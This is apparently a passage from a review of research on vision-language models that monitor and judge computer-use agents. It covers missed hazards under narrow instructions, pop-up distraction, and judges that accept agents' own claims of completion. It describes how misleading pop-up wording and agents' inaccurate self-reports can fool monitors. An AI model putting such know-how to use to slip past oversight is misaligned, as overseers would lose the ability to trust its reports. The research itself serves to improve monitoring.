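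When Shin reran the focused condition, the models still completed the assigned nodule work-up in 91% of cases. The two OpenAI models both completed the work-up and left out the critical finding in 69% to 75% of cases. They would have scored highly on a test that graded only the work-up.

The 8% figure is probably too low, because the two language models that judged the responses read only the first 1,500 characters of each. In the repeat run, where the judges read the full text, the two OpenAI models reported the critical finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice as often as before. Changes to the models in the three weeks between the runs may explain some of that increase. One judge, Haiku, was also one of the models tested, but excluding its verdicts on its own answers changed no result by more than five percentage points.

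### A star on a chest X-ray

The second study was closer to the gorilla experiments. Shin made 48 test images by adding a yellow star or a faint translucent disc, 4% as wide as the image, over the left or right lung in 12 images. The narrow instruction was to count the pairs of ribs, and the open instruction was to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". These are the results for the star.

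| Model | Reported star: open | Reported star: counting ribs | Reportable stars omitted while counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 54% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 50% | 37% |

The last column is calculated from Shin's counts and significance tests, using the definition of the gap. Shin's tables instead give the difference between the two rates, which understates the gap for models that missed some stars under both instructions.

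The open instruction came close to giving the answer away by mentioning artificial objects, and it also produced false alarms. On 11 images with nothing added, GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object in four, Sonnet in two, GPT-4o mini in one and Haiku in none. Some of GPT-4o's correct reports may therefore have been guesses. It reported 86% of the added objects on those same images, and a standard correction for guessing lowers this to about 78%:

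(0.86 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.78

That is still far from the 0% it reported while counting ribs.

Shin later found that two of the 12 images were duplicates, one was a labelled anatomical drawing, and another was a photograph of old X-ray equipment. On the remaining eight, the OpenAI models still reported nothing while counting, and Sonnet reported the star 56% of the time, compared with 94% under the open instruction. Sonnet's gap for the disc was smaller, 81% compared with 100%, and this difference of three images could be chance. No model reported an object while counting that it had missed under the open instruction, which should have happened sometimes if the answers had only varied at random between runs.

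### Stronger models and longer answers

Shin also gave 24 of the written radiology scenarios to three flagship models. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, reported none of the critical findings under the focused or the strict instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of them under either instruction. GPT-5 often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned no answer, so its focused comparison covers only nine scenarios and its strict one 21.

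Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83% to 96% of the findings under the same instructions, and one answer began with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". The model still reported 96% when told that mentioning any other finding was forbidden and would count as a failure.

Capability alone therefore doesn't predict the size of the gap. Shin suggests that companies may differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers when they train their models, but did not test this. Shin ran the tests in June 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since, so an operator needs to measure the gap for the model in use.

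The length of the answer may also matter. With a single narrow question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the critical finding. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku's reporting rate rose from 0% to 88%. Shin concludes that a narrow task limits how much the answer covers, leaving little room for findings nobody asked about. But the OpenAI models' reporting rate stayed at 0% even when their answers grew longer, and the number of questions changed along with the length. Asking for a longer answer to the same single question would better isolate the effect of length.

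### When salience helps and when it doesn't

The gap was smaller in 36 written driving scenarios. The focused instruction was to report the status of the vehicle ahead, and the hazards it didn't mention included a child entering the road. The four models from the first study reported 58% to 97% of these hazards under that instruction, and still reported 8% to 33% when told to report only the vehicle ahead.

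Shin attributes the difference to the driving hazards being more salient. If so, salience can help a monitor, because the model may report a striking hazard even when asked about something else. But a written scenario has no colours or sizes, so a child running into the road stands out because of what it means, which is closer to relevance than to visual salience. The child also affects what a driver should do next more directly than a collapsed lung affects the description of a nodule.

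People show a similar pattern. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which participants viewed road scenes for 1.5 seconds and judged whether each was safe to drive in. About 10% did not report a child running towards the road, while more than half missed an adult or child standing beside it. Here too, the running child was the more urgent danger, so its appearance may not be the reason people noticed it.

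The X-ray images are a better test of the effect of appearance, and they show no clear advantage for the more salient object. While counting ribs, Sonnet reported a faint disc more often than a yellow star (70% against 54%), although the star should be easier to spot. On the genuine radiographs, Haiku reported 50% of the stars and 40% of the discs. The OpenAI models reported neither.

Making the sharing icon in the file-storage program bright red would probably help a monitor that is checking for exposed files, but it might not help one that is only checking whether the agent submitted a form.

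### Is the model only following instructions?

Shin argues that instructions cause people, as well as models, to miss things. Shin is replying to the objection that a model told to count ribs does nothing wrong by counting only ribs, and that "blindness" is a misleading word for obedience. Viewers miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. In a medical example that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

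This reply establishes a similar cause, but the failures may differ. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers four increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. Only one person who had missed the event at the first question reported it at a later one, whereas most of the models reported the star when given a different instruction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models received the image again while the viewers had to rely on memory. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) also explains that there is some evidence that people take in more than they report. Still, it is more accurate to say that the models failed to mention the star than that they failed to see it.

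A monitor that fails to mention a visible hazard may only be following its instruction, but that doesn't make it safe. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists are typically expected to report significant findings outside the question they were asked, although many of these findings need no action and can lead to needless worry and treatment. Few patients would accept a radiologist not mentioning a collapsed lung because the question was only about a nodule. Most of the models Shin tested did not reliably report things outside their instructions, so an operator who expects a monitor to do this has to include it in the instruction.

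### Evidence from other studies

Shin's experiments are the work of a single author, and no other research group appears to have repeated them. The nearest independent evidence comes from Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They made 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, and that difference makes a harmless request dangerous. In one pair, the item on a child's saucer becomes a laundry detergent pod. They asked three open VLMs whether each combination of image and request was safe.

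The models judged an unsafe image to be safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they correctly answered a direct yes-or-no question about the hazard, such as whether the item was a detergent pod. In 54 of the 78, they answered correctly for both the safe and the unsafe image, which is less likely to be luck. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Gemma 4 recognised 25 of the 32 hazards it had judged safe, and Muse Glimmer recognised 22 of 24.

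Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also traced where information about the hazard was lost. When a model recognised the hazard but still judged the image safe, the visual tokens for the edited region carried as much information about the hazard as they did in correctly judged pairs. The text tokens after the image, which should pick up that information, picked up only 9% to 20% of the normal amount when the question was about safety, compared with 75% to 85% when it was about the object itself. Strengthening the connection between these text tokens and the most important visual tokens recovered 32 of 59 such hazards, but this requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

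These models had been asked about safety, so a narrow task can't explain their failure. They didn't connect what they recognised with what it meant for the request. Broadening a monitor's instruction from "Did the agent submit the form?" to "Is this screen safe?" may therefore still leave hazards unreported, even ones the model would recognise if asked about them by name.

*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes a similar case. A user sent a photograph of a building and asked where the elevator might be, and the model gave directions that ignored flames visible in the picture. The paper classed the example as ambiguous because the photograph might not have shown the user's current surroundings. *MixRea* (2026) tests for inattentional blindness with 2,246 written questions. The best reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 42.8% consistency, but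 Shin notes that the test has no reportability control, so some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes in reasoning.

### A second, open-ended pass

An operator could list the hazards that matter, as some surveillance video prompts do by naming types of anomaly. Research on people suggests that a model given such a list might still miss hazards that aren't on it. In 2010, Daniel Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who already expected a gorilla. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, they were so intent on watching for the gorilla that they overlooked other unexpected events.

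Shin instead tested a second model with an open-ended task. GPT-4o mini first wrote a focused report on each of 24 written radiology scenarios and mentioned none of the critical findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and was asked to flag any critical finding the report omitted, and it caught all 24.

Shin also ran the critic on 24 matching scenarios with no critical finding, because a critic that always raised an alarm would have caught all 24 hazards too. It raised a false alarm in three of them (12%), but never invented an emergency. In one, it disputed how the report had classified the nodule, and in the other two it objected that the report had left out statements that something was normal or stable.

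At 95% confidence, with so few scenarios, the true detection rate could be as low as 86% and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Those ranges may be too narrow, because the 24 scenarios contained only six different critical findings.

The critic's success is also unsurprising, since Sonnet had already reported nearly every critical finding in the written cases when asked openly. Images are likely to be harder. Under the open instruction, the models reported 67% to 96% of the added objects, depending on the model and the object, and GPT-4o raised false alarms on 36% of the clean images. A second pass over screenshots would probably miss more and raise more false alarms than it did on text, and the extra call would add cost.

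Looking for other hazards may not require a separate pass. Shin did not test combining the nodule work-up and a request for anything else urgent in one instruction. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), models often went along with flawed requests, such as questions about objects missing from the image, but pointed out the problem after simple changes to the prompt. If the same works for hazards, a monitor could check whether the agent submitted the form and, in the same answer, report anything else on the screen that needs attention.

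## Pop-ups and other distractions on an agent's screen

A monitor asked to report anything that needs attention could still report the pop-up and miss the sharing icon. The closest evidence comes from computer-use agents, which work towards a goal on screens that also contain irrelevant items. Their clicks show whether they responded to something relevant to the goal or to a distraction.

### Gold, distracted and invalid actions

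In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided each screen into content the agent needed for the user's goal and irrelevant content that might suggest another goal. The agent saw the screen once and proposed one action. A "gold" action served the user's goal, a "distracted" action followed the irrelevant content, and an "invalid" action was not one the agent could take on that screen. The 1,198 screens covered four settings.

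| Setting | Screens | Distraction | Gold action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 662 | A box on a shop's homepage suggesting something else | Decline or close the box |
| Search | 250 | An invented result among real ones | Click a real result |
| Recommendations | 176 | An invented product among real ones | Click a real, related product |
| Chat | 110 | Messages explaining how to do something else | Click the button the user needs |

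All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Averaged over the four settings, GPT-4o took a distracted action 9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, and GLM-4v 28%. SeeClick, a small model trained to operate screens, had the lowest rate at 7%, but 47% of its actions were invalid, and a model can have a low distraction rate just because it seldom produces a usable action.

Only the pop-up setting provides much evidence about visual salience. An invented search result looks like the real ones around it, so anything that attracts the model to it must be in the text. A model clicking results at random would also sometimes click the invented one.

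### Why a list of the buttons did not reliably help

The researchers tested the models in three ways. In the first, the model received the goal and the screenshot. In the second, it listed the possible actions before choosing one. In the third, the researchers supplied a correct list of actions without saying which were distractions. If models followed pop-ups because they couldn't identify the alternatives, the supplied list should have helped.

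The next table gives results for the pop-up setting. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show the share of valid actions that were distracted.

| Model | Distracted: screenshot only | Distracted: list supplied | Share of valid actions: screenshot only | Share of valid actions: list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 26.0% | 7% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 21.7% | 13% | 22% |
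| CogAgent | 30.6% | 53.3% | 37% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 22.4% | 72.4% | 93% | 83% |
| SeeClick | 2.2% | 12.4% | 25% | 14% |

The distraction rate rose for all five models, but for different reasons. Without the list, LLaVA-1.6 gave invalid answers 76% of the time. The list turned most of these into valid actions, many of them distracted, but the share of its valid actions that were distracted fell. GPT-4o could already find the buttons without the list, which made it choose the wrong one more often. Across all ten models, the distracted share of valid actions rose for five and fell for five.

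The list therefore solves the problem of perceiving the options, but not that of choosing between them. Ma and colleagues also point out that closing a pop-up has little obvious connection with the user's goal. A model that looks for the action whose wording best fits "browse the website" may pass over "No thanks", especially if the list doesn't show the pop-up covering the page.

Results in the other settings were mixed too. On search pages, the supplied list cut GLM-4v's distraction rate from 36% to 3% but raised GPT-4o's from 2% to 15%. Making the model write its own list was often worse than either alternative. In the pop-up setting, writing its own list lowered GPT-4o's share of gold actions from 87% to 38%, mostly because invalid actions increased.

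### Reading the screen as text

Some agents receive an accessibility tree, with or without a screenshot. Programs provide this text description mainly for screen readers, and it lists the type, name and state of each element on the screen. In the file-storage program's tree, the pop-up might be a few lines beginning with "dialog", and the sharing icon might be a single line reading "button: anyone with the link". The tree omits the pop-up's size, colour and central position, but it may also omit the icon's meaning if the developer didn't name the icon.

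In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to pop-ups in the accessibility tree. They froze an agent's work just before a decision, inserted an advertisement, survey or notification into the tree, and asked the model for its next action. Another model judged whether that action was faithful to the task and the screen.

Most of the 13 models almost never failed when a pop-up appeared. The failure rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pop-ups were by far the easiest situation in the benchmark. When the user's goal was impossible, for example, GPT-4o failed 59% of the time.

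Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are slightly more susceptible to pop-ups, but almost all the evidence for this comes from the two Claude models. They also contrast their low rates with those from screenshot studies. Removing the pop-up's appearance may well have lowered the rates, but the studies also differed in their tasks, pop-ups and scoring. A fair comparison would show one model the same pop-up as an image and as text.

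Text does not always protect an agent either, as GPT-4o's response to the supplied list shows. One possible reason is that a full accessibility tree preserves the surrounding page and marks the pop-up as a separate dialog, while a bare list of actions presents the pop-up's buttons in the same way as every other option.

### Interrupting agents at work

A single decision doesn't show whether an agent can recover from a distraction. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added nine kinds of ordinary disturbance to OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, and let agents work from screenshots alone. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed with no disturbance and with three disturbances that change what is on the screen.

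| Model | Clean screen | Pop-ups | Subtitles | Marks on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 23.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 15.5% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 1.9% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

Pop-ups hurt performance more than subtitles or marks for every model in the table. This is partly because a pop-up can cover the button the agent needs, and closing it uses up one of a limited number of steps. But Sun and colleagues also observed UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicking on pop-ups that didn't cover the correct button at all. Their sample pop-up reads "Please click", so the agent may have responded to the request rather than to the size or position of the box.

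These models date from 2024 and 2025 and completed few tasks even on a clean screen. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in seven agent programs on 207 web and phone tasks. Six of the programs used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at a task, which counted as completed if any attempt succeeded.

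Every agent did worse when the researchers added everyday interference. The best one completed 85.6% of its tasks on clean screens and 71.4% with interference, a relative drop of 16.6%. Relative drops ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%, although the largest was a fall from 14 completed phone tasks to 3. The scores count the best of three attempts, which probably hides some distraction, since a user normally gets only the first.

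Wu and colleagues sorted 42 types of interference into four categories. Visual interference, which changes how the screen looks, reduced task completion by 16.0%. The drop was 23.1% for interference with how controls respond, 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content, and 35.3% for delays and interruptions.

The 16.0% is a poor measure of the effect of salience. On phones, the visual category includes larger fonts and a rotated screen as well as promotions and overlays. Incoming calls and notification banners stand out at least as much as a promotion, but they are classed as interruptions. Both eliminated every success, but each probably covered only about five tasks, since the 35 phone tasks were spread over seven types of interference.

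Visual interference also changed the steps agents took to reach their goal more than any other category of interference did. When agents succeeded both with and without interference, turning one run into the other meant adding, removing or replacing a number of steps equal, on average, to 81% of the length of the clean run. The figure was 160% for pop-ups and similar items with a very small close button. Some of this difference would occur anyway, because two clean runs of the same agent also differ.

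Access to the page's underlying structure made no consistent difference. OpenManus, which worked from text without screenshots, had the smallest relative drop, but an agent that saw only screenshots had the next smallest. The agents differed in many other ways, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

Interference also made agents less safe. In 98.6% of runs without interference, Anthropic's agent avoided actions and consequences that the researchers had marked as unsafe. With interference, that share fell to 78.6%. For one of the phone agents, it fell from 100% to 54.3%.

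*ENVS* (2026) describes a design for a new test, OSWorld-Noisy, that would make such failures easier to interpret. A simulated second user opens windows and triggers notifications while the agent works, but never types into the agent's windows or touches the files that determine its score. The agent can undo every interruption in a few steps, so the interruptions can't cause a failure by making the task impossible.

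### Choosing between equal options

In all these experiments, one action is better than the others, so an agent's mistake may come from misjudging relevance. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by making all the options equally good. They told seven models to choose at random, switched off their reasoning, and repeated each question 50 times. If one of four options comes up far more than the roughly 12.5 times expected by chance, relevance can't be the reason.

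One image showed a row of four roses, identical except for a 1% blur at the edge of the third, too slight for people to notice without close comparison. The table shows how many times each model chose the blurred rose.

| Model | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 50 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 36 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28 | 25 |
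| GPT-5.1 | 25 | under 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 26 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | under 10 | under 10 |

Chance alone would rarely take a count above 19. The researchers summarise such results with a randomness index, where *pₖ* is the share of choices that went to option *k* and *K* is the number of options:

randomness index = −Σₖ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* / ln *K*

The index is 1 if the model picks all options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Claude's English answers, 44 for the blurred rose and 6 for one other option, give an index of about 0.26.

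GPT-5.1 spread its choices fairly widely when the images differed in blur, but almost always picked the same option when they differed in brightness. Across five tests, which also covered opacity and depth of colour, every model showed a clear preference at least once, but none did so every time. A monitor's resistance to one kind of visual difference is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to another, or of a different model's resistance.

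The design separates salience from relevance, but not from position. The blurred rose was third in the row, and when Zheng and colleagues offered four empty options labelled A to D, most models preferred C. Some of the preference for the third rose may therefore come from its position rather than the blur. Moving the blur to each of the four roses in turn would separate the two effects.

A model can also favor a position over a conspicuous mark. In a grid of nine cells with only the top-left one filled, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the middle-right cell in 49 of 50 English trials. In Chinese, it chose the filled cell 35 times. The image was the same in both languages, so its appearance can't explain the difference.

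In these cases, the model also has no better basis for choosing. A slight visual preference might decide between identical roses but have no effect once one option is clearly relevant.

### Prominence and persuasion

A pop-up usually stands out visually and contains a request. Either its prominence or the request could cause an agent to click on it, and the two causes need different remedies. Making the pop-up smaller might make it less prominent, but would not remove the request.

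Zheng and colleagues found that differences in blur or brightness shifted the seven models' choices in different directions, but all seven overwhelmingly chose an option labelled "Recommended", even though they were still told to choose at random. Another test showed the models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and asked them to name the animal they saw. Six of the seven answered "dog" every time in both languages. The drawing was sparse and the word was prominent, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but it shows how much text in an image can matter.

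Research on deliberate attacks is consistent with this. When Ma and colleagues reworded pop-ups to mislead the agent but kept the layout the same, GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5% to 33–40%. The reworded pop-ups covered only eight user goals.

In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) varied the appearance and wording of pop-ups separately, and a benchmark for monitors could do the same. Both of the models they compared in detail were misled more often, on average, when the pop-up's text related to the user's request. Larger boxes made one model more vulnerable but had no consistent effect on the other. Each model resisted red text better than black text in five of six comparisons, mostly by a small margin. In a separate test with a third model, a pop-up at the top of the screen did more harm than the same one in the middle, which centre bias would not predict.

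The results don't fully isolate the effect of prominence. The larger boxes also covered more of the screen. Even the unrelated text urged the agent to click, so the study had no neutral pop-up for comparison.

| Test | Appearance | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred rose (Zheng and colleagues) | Varied | None | Strength and direction of the preference depend on the model |
| "Recommended" label (Zheng and colleagues) | A label added | Varied | All models drawn to the same option |
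| Pop-ups as text (Zhang and colleagues) | Removed | Kept | Failure rates of 0% to 15% |
| Pop-up styles (Yan and colleagues) | Varied | Varied separately | Related wording misleads more; greater prominence does not consistently do so |
| Working agents (Sun and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) | Varied | Varied along with it | Performance falls, but the cause is unclear |

Wording has a more consistent effect than prominence in these tests. Prominence still matters, because a model has to read a pop-up before the wording can influence it, and large text in the middle of the screen is easier to read than small text at the edge. None of the studies measured how wording and prominence combine when a small but relevant target is also on the screen.

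### What a monitor might do with the same screen

None of these experiments tested a monitor, so everything in this part is inference.

A monitor can't click, so a pop-up's request to click should affect it less than it affects an agent. A monitor also doesn't use up steps closing pop-ups. The drops in agents' success rates therefore probably overstate how much the same pop-ups would harm a monitor's judgement.

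An agent can close a pop-up and look at what was underneath, but a monitor that receives a single screenshot can't. If the pop-up covers the sharing icon, even a better model won't be able to see it. The operator would have to supply a screenshot from before the pop-up appeared or after the agent closed it, or an accessibility tree that still lists the covered elements.

Persuasive text could also affect a monitor without requesting any action. For example, a pop-up that reads "Your files are secure" bears directly on the question the monitor has to answer. If the finding on related wording applies here, such a message might be more misleading than a brighter advertisement for something else. It could cause the monitor to miss a real problem, while an alarming but irrelevant warning could cause a false alarm.

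The supplied lists suggest that an accessibility tree would only partly help a monitor. It might solve the resolution problem by making the icon's state readable, but the monitor would still have to recognise that "anyone with the link" matters more than the dialog above it.

The drop in agents' safety may be the most important result for an operator. If interruptions make unsafe actions more common, those actions will be concentrated on the cluttered screens where a monitor is most likely to be distracted. The monitor's recall on uncluttered screenshots would then overstate its recall in use. The risk could be greater if the agent and the monitor run on the same model, because a screen that misleads one may mislead the other.

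## Judging a computer-use agent from its screenshots

Nobody appears to have tested how pop-ups affect monitors, but researchers have often tested VLMs on the related job of deciding, from the record of an agent's work, whether it completed its task. Developers use these "judges" to score agents and to choose their training examples. Like a monitor, a judge has to find the decisive detail on a screen, but it does this after the agent has finished, whereas a monitor may have to raise an alarm while the agent is still working.

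Most of the evidence concerns whether a task succeeded, which is a separate question from whether anything harmful happened. An agent could submit a form as instructed but make a file of customer records public along the way, or it could get stuck on a login page and fail without harming anyone.

### What a judge receives and returns

The simplest input for a judge is the instruction and the final screenshot. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gave these to five VLMs, and each returned a verdict of "done" or "not done" and a probability that the task was complete. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supplied the last five screenshots, along with the agent's actions and stated reasoning at every step. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) supplied up to 300 screenshots and a log of actions, and asked for a verdict, a confidence level, an explanation and, if the task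 had failed, the type of mistake.

Other judges select their evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges of web tasks, including its own Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Screenshots | Log of actions | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 of a long run | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | Up to five, chosen for relevance to the task | Yes | No |
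| Universal Verifier | The most relevant ones for each criterion of success | Yes | Yes |

Sending every screenshot at full size is rarely practical. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a request with hundreds of screenshots came to 500 megabytes, and the researchers could get such requests to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Lù and colleagues shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels for judges that received the whole run at once. At that size, the sharing icon is about as hard to read as it is with the cheapest image settings.

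### Success from the final screenshot

Sumyk and Kosovan used three sets of desktop tasks: macOSWorld for Macs, Windows Agent Arena for Windows and OSWorld for Linux. Each set has its own rules for checking whether an agent succeeded, and the researchers treated the results of those checks as correct. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Accuracy: macOSWorld | Accuracy: Windows Agent Arena | Accuracy: OSWorld | Brier score: macOSWorld | Brier score: Windows Agent Arena | Brier score: OSWorld |
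|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% | 0.058 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.141 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.134 |

The paper doesn't report what share of the runs succeeded, so the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. If 70% of the runs on Windows Agent Arena failed, a judge that always answered "not done" would do about as well as these models. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82% on macOSWorld, although it shrinks screenshots too much to read most small text. Many of its correct verdicts probably came from coarse cues or guessing the more common outcome.

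The Brier score measures how close a judge's stated probabilities come to what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of runs, *pᵢ* is the judge's probability that run *i* succeeded, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. A probability of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the run succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

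GPT-4o's score of 0.091 on Windows Agent Arena looks almost too good, given that the model got 29% of the verdicts wrong. If each verdict was the outcome it considered more likely, every wrong one added at least 0.25 to the sum, and together they account for at least 0.073 of the 0.091. In that case, its average confidence in its wrong verdicts was at most about 56%, and it was nearly certain of most of the right ones. An operator could then catch almost every error by sending the uncertain cases to a person. But the paper doesn't give the cut-off between "done" and "not done", so this needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

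To compare the judges with one another, Sumyk and Kosovan used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

*pₒ* is the share of runs on which two judges agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Suppose two judges each accept half of the runs and agree on 85% of them. Chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.76 on macOSWorld, 0.71 on OSWorld and 0.66 on Windows Agent Arena. Kappa for the other pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.69.

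Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement between judges as a sign that the screenshot may not settle the question. But judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.71 among the best newer judges, which tended to fail on the same difficult runs. A majority vote of three was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge.

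The rules used as ground truth are also sometimes wrong. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 71 runs in another benchmark where an AI judge and the rule-based check disagreed. A person who rechecked these runs, without knowing which verdict came from which, agreed with the AI judge on 48. Some of the errors reported in *CUAAudit* may therefore be errors in the benchmarks' rules.

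### Newer judges accept too many failures

*OSReward* uses human labels instead. Three people independently reviewed each of 1,019 runs on the web, phones, Windows and Linux, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of runs the reviewers disagreed on. The table gives results for six of the 27 judges.

| Judge | All runs: accuracy | All runs: successes accepted | All runs: failures caught | Hard runs: accuracy | Hard runs: failures caught |
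|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would match the best accuracy on them. The share of failures caught matters more to a monitor's operator than accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differ much more in that share than in overall accuracy. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

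All of these models have newer successors, but price may keep an operator from using the strongest ones. Judging the full set once with Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents a run. The best judge that cost less than $3 for the full set was 57.0% accurate on the hard runs.

Stricter judges can also reject more successful runs. Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier against human labels on two sets of web tasks. It accepted 1% and 8% of the failed runs, compared with 45% and 60% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% and 40% for WebJudge. But it also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets. When the researchers upgraded WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the share of failures it accepted in the first set fell from 45% to 10%, while the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The upgrade mostly made the judge stricter, and its agreement with people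 improved only modestly.

People also miss failures. After reading the Universal Verifier's explanation, human reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier caught failures the reviewers had missed.

### Relying on the agent's own account

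Sun, Cheng and colleagues changed one part of the judges' input at a time to see what determined the verdict. Showing three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point, and varying the number from one to 16 changed it by two or three points, with no consistent trend. Removing the agent's actions and stated reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. For comparison, running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, reversed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

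This helps explain why judges mark so many failed runs as successful. If an agent ends a failed run by reporting that it has finished, a judge that gives the text more weight than the screen is likely to accept the report. Removing only the reasoning lowered the score by 1.8 points, so the list of actions made up much of the useful text.

Screenshots matter more when a judge has no stated reasoning to read, as in *AgentHorizon*, which uses recordings of people's actions. Each person recorded two similar tasks, and the researchers created failures by pairing each recording with the other task's instruction. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows a pentagon. The logo looks finished, so a judge has to check the shape.

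Lù and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 57.7% when given the instruction and the actions but no screenshots, and 49.1% when given the instruction and only the final screenshot. The judges in *CUAAudit* did much better from a final screenshot, probably because many of the failed runs they judged looked unfinished.

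The hard runs in *OSReward* also suggest how a visual mistake could pass from agent to judge. Judges were worse at catching failures where the agent misread the screen than failures of planning, which often show in the agent's written reasoning. If a pop-up causes an agent to overlook an open padlock, the agent may write that the file is private. The judge could repeat that error even if the pop-up didn't distract it, so making the judge less sensitive to large objects wouldn't help.

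### One decisive screenshot among many

Wan and colleagues came closest to testing whether competing images distract a judge. They selected 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always showed that screenshot to the judge, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. They then added either other screenshots from the same run or images of noise that used the same number of tokens.

Adding more real screenshots lowered the judge's F1 for recognising successful runs from 68 to 61. Its precision fell from 56% to 45% while its recall rose slightly, so it was accepting more failed runs as successful. Adding noise images did not lower the score, so neither the length of the input nor the number of images can explain the drop. Readable content from the same run caused it, perhaps because earlier screens looked like evidence of progress.

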